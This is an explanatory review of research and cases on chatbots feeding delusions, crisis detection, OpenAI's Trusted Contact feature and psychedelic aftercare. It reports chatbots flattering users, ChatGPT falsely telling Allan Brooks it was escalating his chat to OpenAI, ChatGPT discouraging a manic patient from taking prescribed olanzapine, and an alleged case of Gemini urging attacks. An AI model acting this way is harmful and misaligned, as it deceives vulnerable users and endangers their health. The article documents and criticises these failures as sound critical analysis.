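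The larger problem is that the study had no comparison group. The team left out logs with no sign of delusions, so the study can't show whether these users' chatbots behaved differently from anyone else's.

### Who was leading whom?

In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), much of the same team used chat logs from 19 people to study whether the user or the chatbot was driving the delusions. In their statistical model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional, and this effect fades with every turn. They separately estimated the user's effect on the chatbot, the chatbot's effect on the user, and each one's effect on itself.

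| Influence | Turns until half the effect of a message is gone | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | 1.5 times |
| User on their own later messages | 2.40 | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 | 3.0 times |

A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but most of that effect was gone after two turns. The largest influence overall was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once a model has told a user that they are a prophet, the most natural continuation is to keep saying so.

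The model also fitted the logs much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. However, this only means that the chatbot's messages helped to predict what the user would write next. If someone becomes more manic over an evening, both sides of the conversation may get stranger even if the chatbot isn't the cause. The data were also noisy, because human raters disagreed with about a third of the labels that marked a user's message as delusional.

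Mehta's results are decent evidence that chatbots help to keep delusional conversations going. They are much weaker evidence that chatbots start them.

### The case of Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no previous psychiatric diagnosis, began by using ChatGPT to help with his son's schoolwork. Over three weeks in May 2025, he became convinced he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. Olisaeloka and colleagues write that he became anxious and paranoid and was barely sleeping or eating. He spent more than 300 hours in the conversation. He is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT caused his delusions.

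Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained Brooks's transcripts and examined a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages. Automated tools that OpenAI had helped develop to study emotional use of ChatGPT flagged more than 85% of the messages as showing unwavering agreement and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was special. When Brooks finally realized that something was wrong and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it had no ability to do.

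Chandra and colleagues point out that Brooks had suspected earlier that ChatGPT might be flattering him, but he carried on. Asking a different chatbot helped him. Gemini told him that his discovery was almost certainly not real. This fits Mehta's finding, because Gemini had not spent weeks agreeing with him and so had no earlier agreement to stay consistent with. But this is one case, and a second chatbot could just as easily have agreed with him.

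### Did the chatbot cause it?

People with psychosis had delusions about machines long before chatbots existed. A paper from 1919 describes patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, and later patients had similar beliefs about radio, television and satellites. Carlbring and Andersson (2025) argue in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that the current cases continue this history, although they accept that sycophancy may reinforce psychotic thinking. Unlike a radio, a chatbot replies to the patient, which limits the comparison, but the history is still a good reason not to assume that ChatGPT causes the delusions people have about it.

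Heavy chatbot use could also be an early symptom of a manic episode rather than its cause, since a person entering one may want to talk at four in the morning. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider this explanation plausible, and add that the chatbot might then make the illness worse.

Many of the patients also had other risk factors that could explain their symptoms. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) found that substance use, poor sleep and earlier psychiatric problems came up repeatedly in the literature. After about two nights without sleep, one 26-year-old woman came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. She was taking prescription stimulants, and ChatGPT had told her she was "not crazy". She recovered with antipsychotic medicine but relapsed after she stopped taking it and went back to ChatGPT, and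 either change could explain the relapse.

Eugene Torres, an American accountant, is probably the closest case to someone tripping with a chatbot. Chandra and colleagues write that he had no history of mental illness but came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He was taking ketamine, which can make the world feel unreal on its own, but he reportedly increased his intake on the chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family. If so, the drug and the chatbot could each have strengthened the other's effect. The same may be true of the drug-related mania that Shah and Morrin describe.

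The lack of population data is an even bigger problem. The Human Line Project, a support organization, had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026. Roughly 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were typical, about 200,000 of them would develop one in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and some would inevitably have been using it heavily at the time. To show that chatbots add to this number, researchers would have to compare rates of illness among similar people who use chatbots more and less.

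No study seems to have measured how often chatbot use contributes to delusions. *Playing with the dials of belief* calls these delusions "presumably infrequent" but notes that there are no epidemiological or surveillance studies to confirm it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, six conceptual and one a benchmark test. The closest thing to population data is an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, cited by Augustin and colleagues. It found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. This rate is per conversation and doesn't show how many people became ill.

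Danish psychiatric records avoid one of these problems because clinicians wrote them during ordinary care, not in search of a news story. Olsen and colleagues searched notes from September 2022 to June 2025 in a large psychiatric service and found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them. Their median age was 28. Abesadze and colleagues report that the main problems were delusions, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, but clinicians also noted mania, eating disorders and compulsive reassurance-seeking.

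The true number could be higher, because a clinician who never asked about chatbots would have had nothing to write down, or lower, because the notes could not establish that the chatbot caused the deterioration. The records make it more believable that chatbots can worsen an existing illness. But because everyone in them was already receiving psychiatric care, they can't show whether a chatbot can make a healthy person delusional.

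## Can a chatbot recognise an emergency and bring in a human?

A chatbot could prevent some harm by noticing that a user is in danger and bringing in a human. Crisis lines already do this, and they are a fair comparison because their staff can't see the caller either.

### What a psychedelic helpline's records show

The largest set of records comes from Fireside Project, an American helpline whose volunteers talk people through difficult psychedelic trips. In October 2026, *Science Advances* published an analysis of 25,419 calls and text conversations that 220 volunteers had handled since April 2021. Ferreira's *Scientists Analyzed Thousands of Psychedelic Trips. They Found Something Disturbing* (2026) reports that 40.2% of these contacts came from people who were tripping at the time. Dolan's *What 25,000 conversations with a psychedelic helpline show about who seeks help* (2026) reports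 that about a third of all contacts were by text. In those, the volunteer had only typed words to go on, as most chatbots do.

Most callers seem to have been alone. Fireside Project's *Research* puts the share at 66.3% of callers whose surroundings the volunteer recorded. The helpline's 2023 study put it at 40% of all mid-trip callers, including those whose surroundings nobody recorded, so the two figures don't show that tripping alone has become more common.

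Close to half of the people who called mid-trip were in distress, whichever drug they had taken. Emergencies were much rarer. For the five most common drugs, volunteers escalated roughly 1 in 300 conversations (51 of about 15,500) to emergency services or the 988 crisis line.

That is reassuring, but the rate reflects only what the volunteers did, so an emergency they missed would appear in the records as an ordinary call. The rate also leaves out conversations in which nobody recorded a drug. A further 11.6% of all contacts fell outside the helpline's scope, and some of these were medical crises that volunteers redirected to 911 or 988. Others may have come from people who wanted help with alcohol or heroin, which Fireside Project's *Psychedelic Support Line* lists among the drugs it doesn't cover.

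Of the callers who answered the follow-up survey, 86.6% said they would definitely call again. But only 10.9% of volunteers' contacts led to a completed survey. In the 2023 study by Pleet and colleagues, 29.3% of respondents said they might have come to harm without the call. The survey arrives by text the next day, and someone in hospital by then probably won't fill it in, so these surveys can't show how often volunteers miss an emergency.

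### How human helpers judge danger

According to Fireside Project, its volunteers promptly pass a caller on to 911 or 988 if the caller intends to die by suicide, or has a plan or the means to do so. Volunteers don't make medical assessments. In the 2023 study, they were told to ask only questions that built rapport or met the caller's needs, so what they learned depended largely on what the caller chose to mention.

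988 Lifeline's policy requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation, including whether the person has thought about it in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. If the person has had such thoughts, the counsellor completes a fuller safety assessment. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2026) says a person may be at imminent risk if they have the desire to die, the intent to act on it and the capability to do so. Someone who says they wish they wouldn't wake up tomorrow has expressed a desire to die, but the counsellor still has to find out about intent and capability.

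A counsellor who is unsure can consult a supervisor at any hour. If the centre sends an ambulance, staff must confirm that it reached the person, and a supervisor reviews the decision, ideally within 72 hours.

These rules exist partly because crisis lines used to do too little. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) describes a study in which researchers listened to calls in 2003 and 2004. The crisis lines sent emergency services to only six of the 33 callers who were in the middle of a suicide attempt. The finding led to guidelines for callers at imminent risk. In a 2012 study of eight centres, counsellors reported that emergency services went out in 76.8% of attempts in progress. The two studies collected data differently, so the guidelines may not explain all of the improvement.

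Trained people also disagree about when to send help. In a 2007 sample, one centre sent emergency services for 0.5% of calls and another for 8.5%. Differences in who was calling may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

In more recent figures, covering nearly two million calls between 2019 and 2023, counsellors judged about 3.4% of callers to be at imminent risk. About a quarter of those agreed to have emergency services sent, and another quarter had them sent without agreeing. In a further 8.4% of these cases, responders went out but couldn't find the person. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* explains that counsellors can't see a caller's exact location, though in rare cases they can ask a 911 dispatcher to try to trace it.

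### Why an unnecessary call can do harm

Sending an ambulance whenever there is any doubt may not be the safest choice, because an unnecessary rescue could make things worse. 988 Lifeline (2024) warns that the person may have to pay for the ambulance and the hospital and may lose days of work. Money trouble can be part of why someone is suicidal.

Fear of an emergency response may also stop people from asking for help. Drapeau cites a 2023 poll in which 41% of American adults were concerned that using 988 would bring the police. Participants in *Trustworthy Crisis Mental Health Care* had similar fears, and one described how saying the wrong thing to a therapist could bring police to the door. The review *Availability and consumer experience of mental health crisis services in Australia* found that people in crisis found police responses distressing and often said that officers had escalated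 the situation, but were mostly positive about specialist mental health crisis teams.

The best evidence of lasting harm concerns involuntary hospitalization. In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) studied people whom doctors had evaluated for it. Their *FAQ about Involuntary Hospitalization* reports that, in cases where one doctor might admit the patient and another might not, admission raised the risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1%.

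This result doesn't apply to clear emergencies, where doctors would agree, and not every ambulance call ends in a forced admission. But judgement calls would be the hardest cases for an automated detector, and this study suggests that acting on a doubtful one can be dangerous.

Strangers in uniform also become part of the setting for someone who is tripping, and a frightened person may try to run from them. *Designing evaluation infrastructure for psychedelic harm reduction at events* points out that each avoidable hospital visit may also use capacity that someone with a physical emergency needs. These drawbacks don't justify hesitating to call for emergency help when a person has stopped breathing or has overheated.

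### How companies look for danger in a chat

Automated detection usually starts with a classifier, a program that reads a message or a whole conversation and scores how likely it is to involve a risk such as suicidal intent. The system flags the conversation if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but also raises more false alarms, for example about novelists and worried parents.

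Reading the whole conversation can help a chatbot recognise an emergency. A user may mention losing a job in one message and giving away the dog forty messages later, and neither message looks alarming by itself. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the company trains ChatGPT to recognise indirect cues and warning signs that emerge over time.

When a detector flags a conversation, the app can display a helpline number, switch the user to another model or send the conversation to a human reviewer. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was moving some sensitive conversations to models it considered safer. Switching models may improve the next reply, but it doesn't alert anyone outside the chat that the user is in trouble. OpenAI does not appear to have published error rates for its live detectors, so outsiders can't judge how accurate they are.

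### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT lacked adequate safeguards and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*. OpenAI rejects the accusations and regards the case as misuse, saying Raine got around its safety measures.

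The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that the company's systems never ended a conversation or alerted his parents. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If both statements are true, the software detected the danger and ChatGPT responded to it, but nobody who could have gone to him in person found out.

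A 988 counsellor who believes that an attempt is under way has to act, but a flag in a database has no effect unless the company has decided in advance how to respond to it. A more accurate classifier would not fix that. In September 2025, after the family sued, OpenAI introduced alerts for parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. It added a similar feature for adults the next year.

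### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the adult version on 7 May 2026. It works like this:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings, and that person has a week to accept.
2. Automated monitoring looks for talk of suicide or self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. If it finds any, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with them first and suggests ways to begin.
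4. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or app. It says that suicide or self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks them to check in, but it includes nothing from the chat.

This design is sensible because the user agrees to it in advance, a person checks each alert, and a call from a friend is far less invasive than a visit from the police. Some of the people it is meant for had asked for something like it. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, held focus groups with people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that they wanted to choose someone while they were thinking clearly.

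But the feature does nothing for people who haven't set it up, and many may not know it exists. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen ChatGPT mention it. When a colleague opened a new account and asked about it, ChatGPT at first suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers.

Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, also doubts that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts will sign up because a chatbot suggests it. Many people who are seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden on others, and might see naming a contact as another way to burden someone.

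As of September 2026 the feature did not work in ChatGPT's voice mode. Someone who is tripping may find it much easier to talk than to type, so this could exclude some of the users who most need it.

The trusted contacts feature also covers only suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes no alerts for an accidental overdose, a manic episode or a terrifying trip. So Sam Nelson, the student who died of an overdose after asking ChatGPT about drugs, might not have triggered an alert even if the feature had existed and he had signed up.

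An hour is fast for a review team, but it is too slow if a suicide attempt has already begun. The contact may also be asleep or on a plane when the message arrives. OpenAI warns that contacts may not be able to respond right away, but it describes no way to check that they have read the message and no second person to try. By contrast, a 988 centre that sends an ambulance has to find out whether it arrived. OpenAI says Trusted Contact is not an emergency service, and users should not treat it as one.

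### What other companies offer

Other companies have mostly pointed users to a helpline. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that a classifier scans conversations with Claude for signs of suicide risk and shows a banner with links to human support. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, added a pop-up that directs people to a crisis line, and in late 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. Meta said in early 2026 that it was working on alerts for parents whose teenagers discuss self-harm with its AI. None of these announcements included a feature like Trusted Contact for adults.

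Google's Gemini also refers people to crisis lines, but a lawsuit raises doubts about how much that helps. According to heise online, the father of an adult user is suing Google over his son's suicide. He alleges that his son formed a delusional bond with a persona Gemini played, and that Gemini urged the son to carry out armed attacks. Google says Gemini referred the man to a crisis hotline many times. Even if it did, a user who is given a number still has to decide to call, and a delusional person may not think they need help.

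### Why most automatic alerts could be wrong

A company could go further and alert someone automatically whenever its classifier flags a user. Most of those flags could be false alarms, as could most of the cases in OpenAI's own count of users in crisis, because so few users are suicidal. OpenAI's weekly figure is 0.15%, or 1,500 people per million.

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the 1,500 people in danger and wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500. Both rates are assumptions, chosen to be fairly generous. The classifier correctly flags 1,350 people and misses 150, but it also flags 9,985 people who are not in danger. Only about 12% of the 11,335 flags are right.

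The table shows how this changes with other assumed rates.

| At-risk users caught | Others wrongly flagged | Correct flags per million users | At-risk users missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,350 | 150 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 900 | 600 | about 1,000 | 47% |
| 60% | 0.01% | 900 | 600 | about 100 | 90% |

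Cutting false alarms helps a great deal, but a company that does it by raising the alert threshold will usually miss more people in danger. In the last row of the table, nine out of ten alerts are correct, but the system raises no alert for 600 people in danger.

False alarms become more frequent if the 1% applies to each conversation. A user who is safe and has 20 conversations a week would then have about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm that week, assuming the errors are independent.

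Human reviewers can remove many of the mistakes. If they approved 90% of the correct flags in the first row and rejected 90% of the false ones, about 45% of the alerts sent to friends and relatives would still be mistaken.

Reviewing flagged conversations from all users would also take about 21,000 full-time staff, assuming 900 million weekly users and five minutes per flag, because the classifier in the first row would produce about 10 million flags a week. OpenAI can manage with a small team partly because the Trusted Contact reviewers see a conversation only if the user has an active contact.

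Letting people opt in also helps because those who sign up are probably more likely than average to become suicidal, which is why they would want the safeguard. If 5% of them were at risk in a given week, about 83% of the same classifier's alerts would be correct. A crisis line benefits in the same way, because most people don't call one unless something is wrong.

So the right response to a flag depends on how often flags are wrong and how much harm a mistake does. Showing a helpline number to 10,000 people who don't need it does little damage, although interviews by Siddals and colleagues show that it can feel like a rejection. Wrongly telling 10,000 families that a relative may be suicidal would do much more damage. Sending police to 10,000 homes based only on a classifier's output would be indefensible, given the harm forced interventions can do. A chatbot can also ask the user directly,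 as 988 counsellors do, which would settle many doubtful cases without involving anyone else.

### What typed words leave out

All of these systems depend on what the user types, and some emergencies barely show up in text. Siddiqi notes that dangerous overheating can happen even at ordinary recreational doses of MDMA, so a chatbot can't rule it out just because the user took a normal amount. The user may not notice the overheating, because MDMA dulls awareness of the body.

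Users sometimes describe physical symptoms. Nelson allegedly mentioned blurred vision and hiccups in his last hours. A well-designed system could treat such a message as a reason to call an ambulance immediately, but this works only while the person can still type and understands that something is wrong. Garbled messages are ambiguous, because people who are tripping safely also write nonsense. A voice mode might detect slurred speech or laboured breathing if its makers had built and tested it for that.

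Silence is the hardest sign to interpret. A user who stops replying may have fallen asleep, gone to do something else or lost consciousness, and the chat looks the same in each case. Dolan reports that half of Fireside's conversations with human helpers lasted about six minutes or less, so a short exchange that suddenly stops is weak evidence of an emergency.

Fireside partly addresses this problem with a service called TripCheck. Someone planning a trip can book a call in advance, and volunteers will ring more than once during the trip if asked. A chatbot could easily send scheduled messages too. Deciding what to do when nobody answers is harder, because most people who miss a message are fine. To get help to the few who aren't, the company would need to know where the user is and have someone ready to go there, and the user would have to arrange both before taking the drug.

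## Is a chatbot safe to use in the days and weeks after a psychedelic experience?

A chatbot seems much safer to use once the drug has worn off, but mania and psychosis can develop over the following days. The user can type clearly again and wants help making sense of what happened, and overheating and traffic are no longer the main worries. However, a person who is becoming manic may feel better than ever.

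### What aftercare looks for

Sleep is the easiest thing to ask about and one of the most useful. *Extended difficulties following the use of psychedelic drugs* (Evans, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) quotes a person who stayed awake for three days after taking a psychedelic and came to believe that their friends were spies. The belief lasted until the person had taken antipsychotic medicine for months.

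Both high and low moods can carry risks during this period. *Back from the rabbit hole* (Greń, Tylš and colleagues, 2023) describes an "afterglow" of about six to eight weeks, when people tend to be more cheerful and open but also more vulnerable and suggestible. It advises therapists to avoid dogmatic views during this time. People who had expected a cure may instead feel hopeless, and Gorman and colleagues warn that some respond by taking a higher dose or a different psychedelic.

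Memories that resurface need particular care. For *Practitioner perspectives on extended difficulties and optimal support strategies following psychedelic experiences* (2025), Argyri, Krecké and colleagues asked 28 practitioners which problems they saw most. Eight described clients who struggled with painful material that had surfaced during a trip. Some clients wondered whether someone had abused them as children, and the practitioners' answers raised the possibility that such memories were false. A helper who treats the memory as proven, or dismisses it, could do lasting harm to a suggestible person and their family.

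Aftercare also protects people from rash decisions made in a burst of enthusiasm, such as resigning from a job. Gorman and colleagues warn that creative work may still seem unusually meaningful shortly after the trip, and that a sudden change for the better can unsettle a patient's family. The family's worry may be unfounded, but they may also be the first to notice mania.

Greń and colleagues treat rapid speech, restlessness and agitation as signs that a client may need calming before any talk about meaning. They advise referring clients with psychotic symptoms to a psychiatrist while the therapist continues to offer support.

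### How common lasting difficulties are

Evans and colleagues surveyed 608 people whose difficulties after a psychedelic experience had lasted more than a day. Anxiety and fear were the most common complaint in their written accounts. About 9% described sleep problems or nightmares, 6% magical or delusional beliefs, and 5% a psychotic episode. The problems lasted over a year for roughly a third of them and more than three years for a sixth.

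These people joined the survey because something had gone wrong, so the figures can't show how often a trip leads to lasting trouble. Most respondents were white, more than half were American or British, and all relied on memory. According to the paper's abstract, difficulties were shorter when someone knew the dose, but that link was not statistically significant in the regression. Only a harder trip clearly predicted longer difficulties in that analysis. About 90% of respondents still thought psychedelics were worth the risk in a supportive setting.

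*Extended difficulties after psychedelic experiences* (Robinson, Luke and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how common lasting difficulties are, because its 6,476 respondents only needed to have used a psychedelic at least once. Nearly half (48.3%) had at some time had a difficulty lasting more than 24 hours, and 9.9% had one lasting over a year. About 8% had difficulties that lasted at least a month and disrupted daily life, although the paper's conclusion puts this at 6%. The questions covered each person's whole history of psychedelic use, so none of these figures is the risk from a single trip.

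Other surveys have found much lower rates of difficulty. Robinson and colleagues cite an American one in which 6% of users had difficulties lasting longer than a day and 1% had them for more than a year. Differences in wording may explain part of the gap. Robinson's team also recruited through psychedelic organisations and social media, and 29% of the people who started their survey did not finish these questions. "Nearly half" is probably too high for psychedelic users in general, but even the lower figures mean that many people need some help afterwards.

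Among those with long, disruptive difficulties, 42.4% had looked for outside support, and 79.1% of those who got it found it helpful. We don't know what kind of support it was. The majority who had not looked for support might find it easiest to open a chatbot.

### What integration therapy offers, and how little of it anyone has tested

Greń and colleagues divide the therapy into two stages. The first takes up to about five one-hour sessions, in which the therapist checks the client's medical history, settles any acute distress, explains which after-effects are common and agrees on goals with the client. They then go through the experience together, and the client interprets it. The client might draw a timeline of the trip or a graph of how their emotions rose and fell. Some people need nothing more, while others go on to a longer second stage that resembles ordinary psychotherapy.

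Researchers haven't agreed on what psychedelic integration is. *Psychedelic integration* (Bathje, Majeski and Kudowor, 2022) found many definitions and a wide range of practices. *Call for evidence-based psychedelic integration* (2024) notes a lack of research on whether specific integration models work.

*Landscape analysis of pre-registered clinical trials involving classical psychedelics* found that only 66 of the 127 trial protocols that included psychotherapy mentioned integration sessions. *Group psychedelic-assisted therapy for mental health conditions* reports that most studies of group treatment offered two or three sessions, usually starting the day after the drug. That may be too few for some patients. In *Participant experiences and recommendations for psychedelic clinical trials and future treatment delivery*, trial participants said they wanted integration to continue after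 the study ended.

The best numbers come from *Psychological Therapy Quantity and Depressive Symptom Reduction in Psychedelic-Assisted Therapy* (Boeker, Catzeflis et al., 2026), which pooled 12 controlled trials with 733 participants. Trials with more hours of preparation tended to report larger improvements in depression, but hours of integration made no visible difference.

That doesn't show that integration is useless, because the trials differed in many other ways, nine of the 12 had a high risk of bias, and the number of hours doesn't measure the quality of the sessions. Depression scores also don't capture everything integration is meant to do. Catching a manic episode during a single follow-up call could be very valuable without changing a trial's average score.

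People other than therapists may also be able to help with integration. The practitioners in Argyri's study recommended individual psychotherapy most often, but in earlier research by some of the same team, psychedelic users mentioned support from peers and the community almost twice as often as therapy. Many said that simply being heard and validated had helped. A chatbot could plausibly provide some of that feeling, but no published trial seems to have tested one for integration, and the most detailed evidence is a single case that went badly.

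### A week of "post-psychedelic integration"

The patient Shah and Morrin describe was a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness. He was under stress from work and gambling debts, and still affected by the death of a parent a few years earlier. At a recreational event he took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol.

Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He was euphoric, his thoughts raced, and he became impulsively sociable with strangers. He also had long, emotional conversations with ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which he said he was using for "post-psychedelic integration". He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that someone should study its link with AI. By his account, ChatGPT encouraged him to contact an academic in the field.

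After about a week, his partner and a friend went with him to an emergency department. He went willingly, but the main problem he recognised was insomnia. Doctors prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic that is also a standard treatment for mania. He refused it and said a chatbot's advice had influenced him. Clinicians detained him under the Mental Health Act because he couldn't make a sound decision about admission and might accidentally hurt himself or someone else. In England and Wales, this kind of detention can last up to 28 days for assessment and initial treatment.

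On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine. He also received sleep medication, occupational and music therapy, and three sessions of psychological treatment. His family restricted his access to his laptop at first, and staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded, so the hospital ended his detention. He stayed on as a voluntary patient before going home.

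He then spent six weeks as a voluntary patient in a private hospital. He was still mildly manic when he arrived, and he stopped taking olanzapine against medical advice, but his symptoms cleared over the following weeks. After he left, he stayed off psychedelics and used chatbots less. His diagnosis was a drug-induced manic episode with psychotic features, though only longer follow-up could rule out bipolar disorder.

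He had used AI reliably at home and at work for years, so he trusted it. As he became attached to the chatbot, he began to ignore his family, friends and doctors. He believed at the time that he was thinking more clearly than ever, but later called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis".

### Where a trained person would have changed course

The man gave Shah and Morrin a transcript that begins after he took the drugs and ends while he was in the emergency department awaiting detention. They published excerpts chosen to illustrate their concerns, so the whole conversation may have been more balanced. But the excerpts contain several replies that no competent integration therapist would have given.

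He first asked how magic mushrooms could "unleash" his potential, how to use them and how to manage the anxiety. ChatGPT's answer focused on the benefits, with a brief caution and advice on how often to take the mushrooms. A therapist following Greń's guidelines would first have asked what he had just taken, what he had mixed it with, and whether he or his close relatives had ever been mentally ill. He had just combined four substances, so those questions should have come before any advice about the next trip.

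His insomnia was probably the best opportunity to intervene. ChatGPT told him to get enough sleep but also wrote, "You're not broken. You're just glowing from the inside out." A trained person would have asked how many hours he had slept. After hearing the answer, they would have stopped discussing what the trip meant, involved his partner and arranged for a doctor to see him urgently.

ChatGPT kept attaching meaning to his experiences. When he asked whether he had "completed life", it replied that he had finished "Level 1 of Enlightenment". He also asked whether he had created a parallel universe. ChatGPT sensibly reinterpreted this as a change in his perception, but it also told him he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness".

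These replies are hard to defend as non-directive because ChatGPT was offering its own theories to a man who was probably unusually suggestible. Greń and colleagues would want a psychiatrist involved once a client seriously wonders whether they have made a universe.

Some of the advice was good. The man was confident about leaving his job for a career in music, and ChatGPT told him not to do it without a plan and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it also offered branding and promotional ideas for spreading his revelations. Its cautions were mostly about timing and presentation, so he could follow all of them and still believe he was a prophet.

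The reply about mania may have been the most dangerous. ChatGPT told him that mania usually involves a loss of insight, which is true, and then praised him for "checking in, wanting care", as if that were evidence against mania. A person can ask what mania is and still be manic, and this man was probably in the emergency department when he asked. ChatGPT also suggested that hospital staff could mistake a spiritual awakening for illness. A helper without medical training would have left the diagnosis to the doctors examining him.

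The chatbot then discouraged him from taking olanzapine and recommended supplements. When he asked whether its answers were right, it said they were "correct for your situation". Patients are entitled to have doubts about an antipsychotic, which can have unpleasant side effects, but a responsible helper encourages them to discuss those doubts with the prescriber.

None of this proves that ChatGPT made him ill. Shah and Morrin call its contribution speculative and consider the drugs a more likely cause, though lost sleep and stress may also have contributed. They note that he may have told ChatGPT in a separate chat to be supportive. The evidence that ChatGPT influenced his refusal of treatment is stronger, because he gave its advice as a reason at the time. But he might have refused the medicine without that advice, since he also stopped taking it weeks later, and Shah and Morrin don't link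 that decision to a chatbot.

### What a chatbot may reasonably do afterwards

Someone who is sleeping, eating and working normally after a trip can probably use a chatbot for limited tasks without much risk. About half of the people in Robinson's survey had never had a difficulty lasting more than a day, and one bad case, with a model that OpenAI has since retired, doesn't show that every use is dangerous. Nobody has tested this properly, though, so it is sensible to choose tasks where a chatbot's agreement can do little harm.

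Gorman's and Greń's teams both recommend journalling. A chatbot can turn dictated notes into a dated record or arrange events on a timeline, much as Alterd users already do. This is safest when the chatbot sorts the user's own words without interpreting them. A paper notebook serves most of the same purposes, and it may suit an agitated person better, since Greń and colleagues discourage screen time as a way of calming down.

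Reminders carry even less risk. An app could ask each morning how many hours the user slept, or remind them that they promised to wait a month before quitting their job. The user should decide beforehand what will happen after a second night of poor sleep, such as a call to a particular friend.

The best use of a chatbot in this period is probably preparing to see a therapist. It can help someone find words for the experience, list the drugs and medicines they took, and write down questions. The task has a natural end, and the therapist will then see the result and can correct it.

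It would be unwise to ask a chatbot whether a returning memory is true, whether a feeling of awakening might be mania, or whether to skip a prescribed medicine. The user may strongly want a particular answer to these questions, and a sycophantic chatbot is more likely to give it.

### What memory and constant availability add

A therapy session ends after an hour, and the client then has days to sleep, see friends and reconsider. The man in the case report described his conversation as "never-ending because the computer can always reply". That availability is part of a chatbot's appeal, but for someone who is becoming manic, the end of a conversation may be one of the few prompts to go to bed, and losing more sleep can make mania worse.

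Memory can also carry a bad interpretation into later chats. If an app has saved a note that the user is going through a spiritual awakening, the next chat may start from that conclusion and add to the feedback loop between user and chatbot. Asking again in a new conversation is an easy check, but memory makes it less reliable. When the man put the same prompt into a different language model, he got a suggestion to speak to a doctor or other healthcare professional. The case report doesn't establish whether ChatGPT's memory feature affected the replies he got.

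The same feature could be useful if its makers designed it for aftercare. An app that stored the date of the trip, the drugs involved and the hours slept each night could detect six bad nights in a row, even if the user mentioned each one only in passing, and urge them to see a doctor.

### Restricting chatbots and asking about them

Advice to use a chatbot carefully probably comes too late for someone who is already manic or psychotic, because the illness impairs the judgement that careful use requires. Shah and Morrin compare the "no ChatGPT" rule to other ways of calming a patient's surroundings, such as reducing harsh noise and light or building a routine.

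The rule also limited the man's right to receive information, which Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. Shah and Morrin considered this justified because he lacked the capacity to make decisions about chatbot use, and because the restriction was narrow, temporary and regularly reviewed. The restriction continued when he went home, but by then he had agreed to it. His partner told the community team, "we do not want him on ChatGPT".

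The only evidence that such a ban works is the recovery of one man, who had also stopped taking drugs, started sleeping and received hospital treatment. A ban could also isolate a patient who relies on a chatbot for company. Blocking chatbots while still allowing calls and messages to friends seems a sensible compromise. Shah and Morrin recommend that clinicians explore such a plan with patients during acute psychosis if there is a clinical reason for it.

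Clinicians first need to know that the patient uses a chatbot. Shah and Morrin suggest asking which models the patient uses, what for, how often, and how this affects their work and relationships. If the chatbot's advice conflicts with the doctor's, they also advise considering chatbot use when assessing the patient's capacity. Relatives can help too. The man's partner described how long and intense his conversations had become.

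epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) describes an American Psychological Association survey in which more than three-quarters of psychologists had patients who discussed using AI for mental health. Among psychologists whose patients used chatbots socially or for mental health, 36% reported patients becoming dependent and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions. These are percentages of psychologists, not of patients. Only 6.3% of those invited completed the survey, and psychologists with a worrying case to report may have been more likely to respond.

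The association's guide tells patients to verify a chatbot's advice and to limit their use so that it doesn't take time from sleep, work or social contact. A clinician could give the same advice to anyone who has recently taken a psychedelic, and ask about their sleep at the next appointment.

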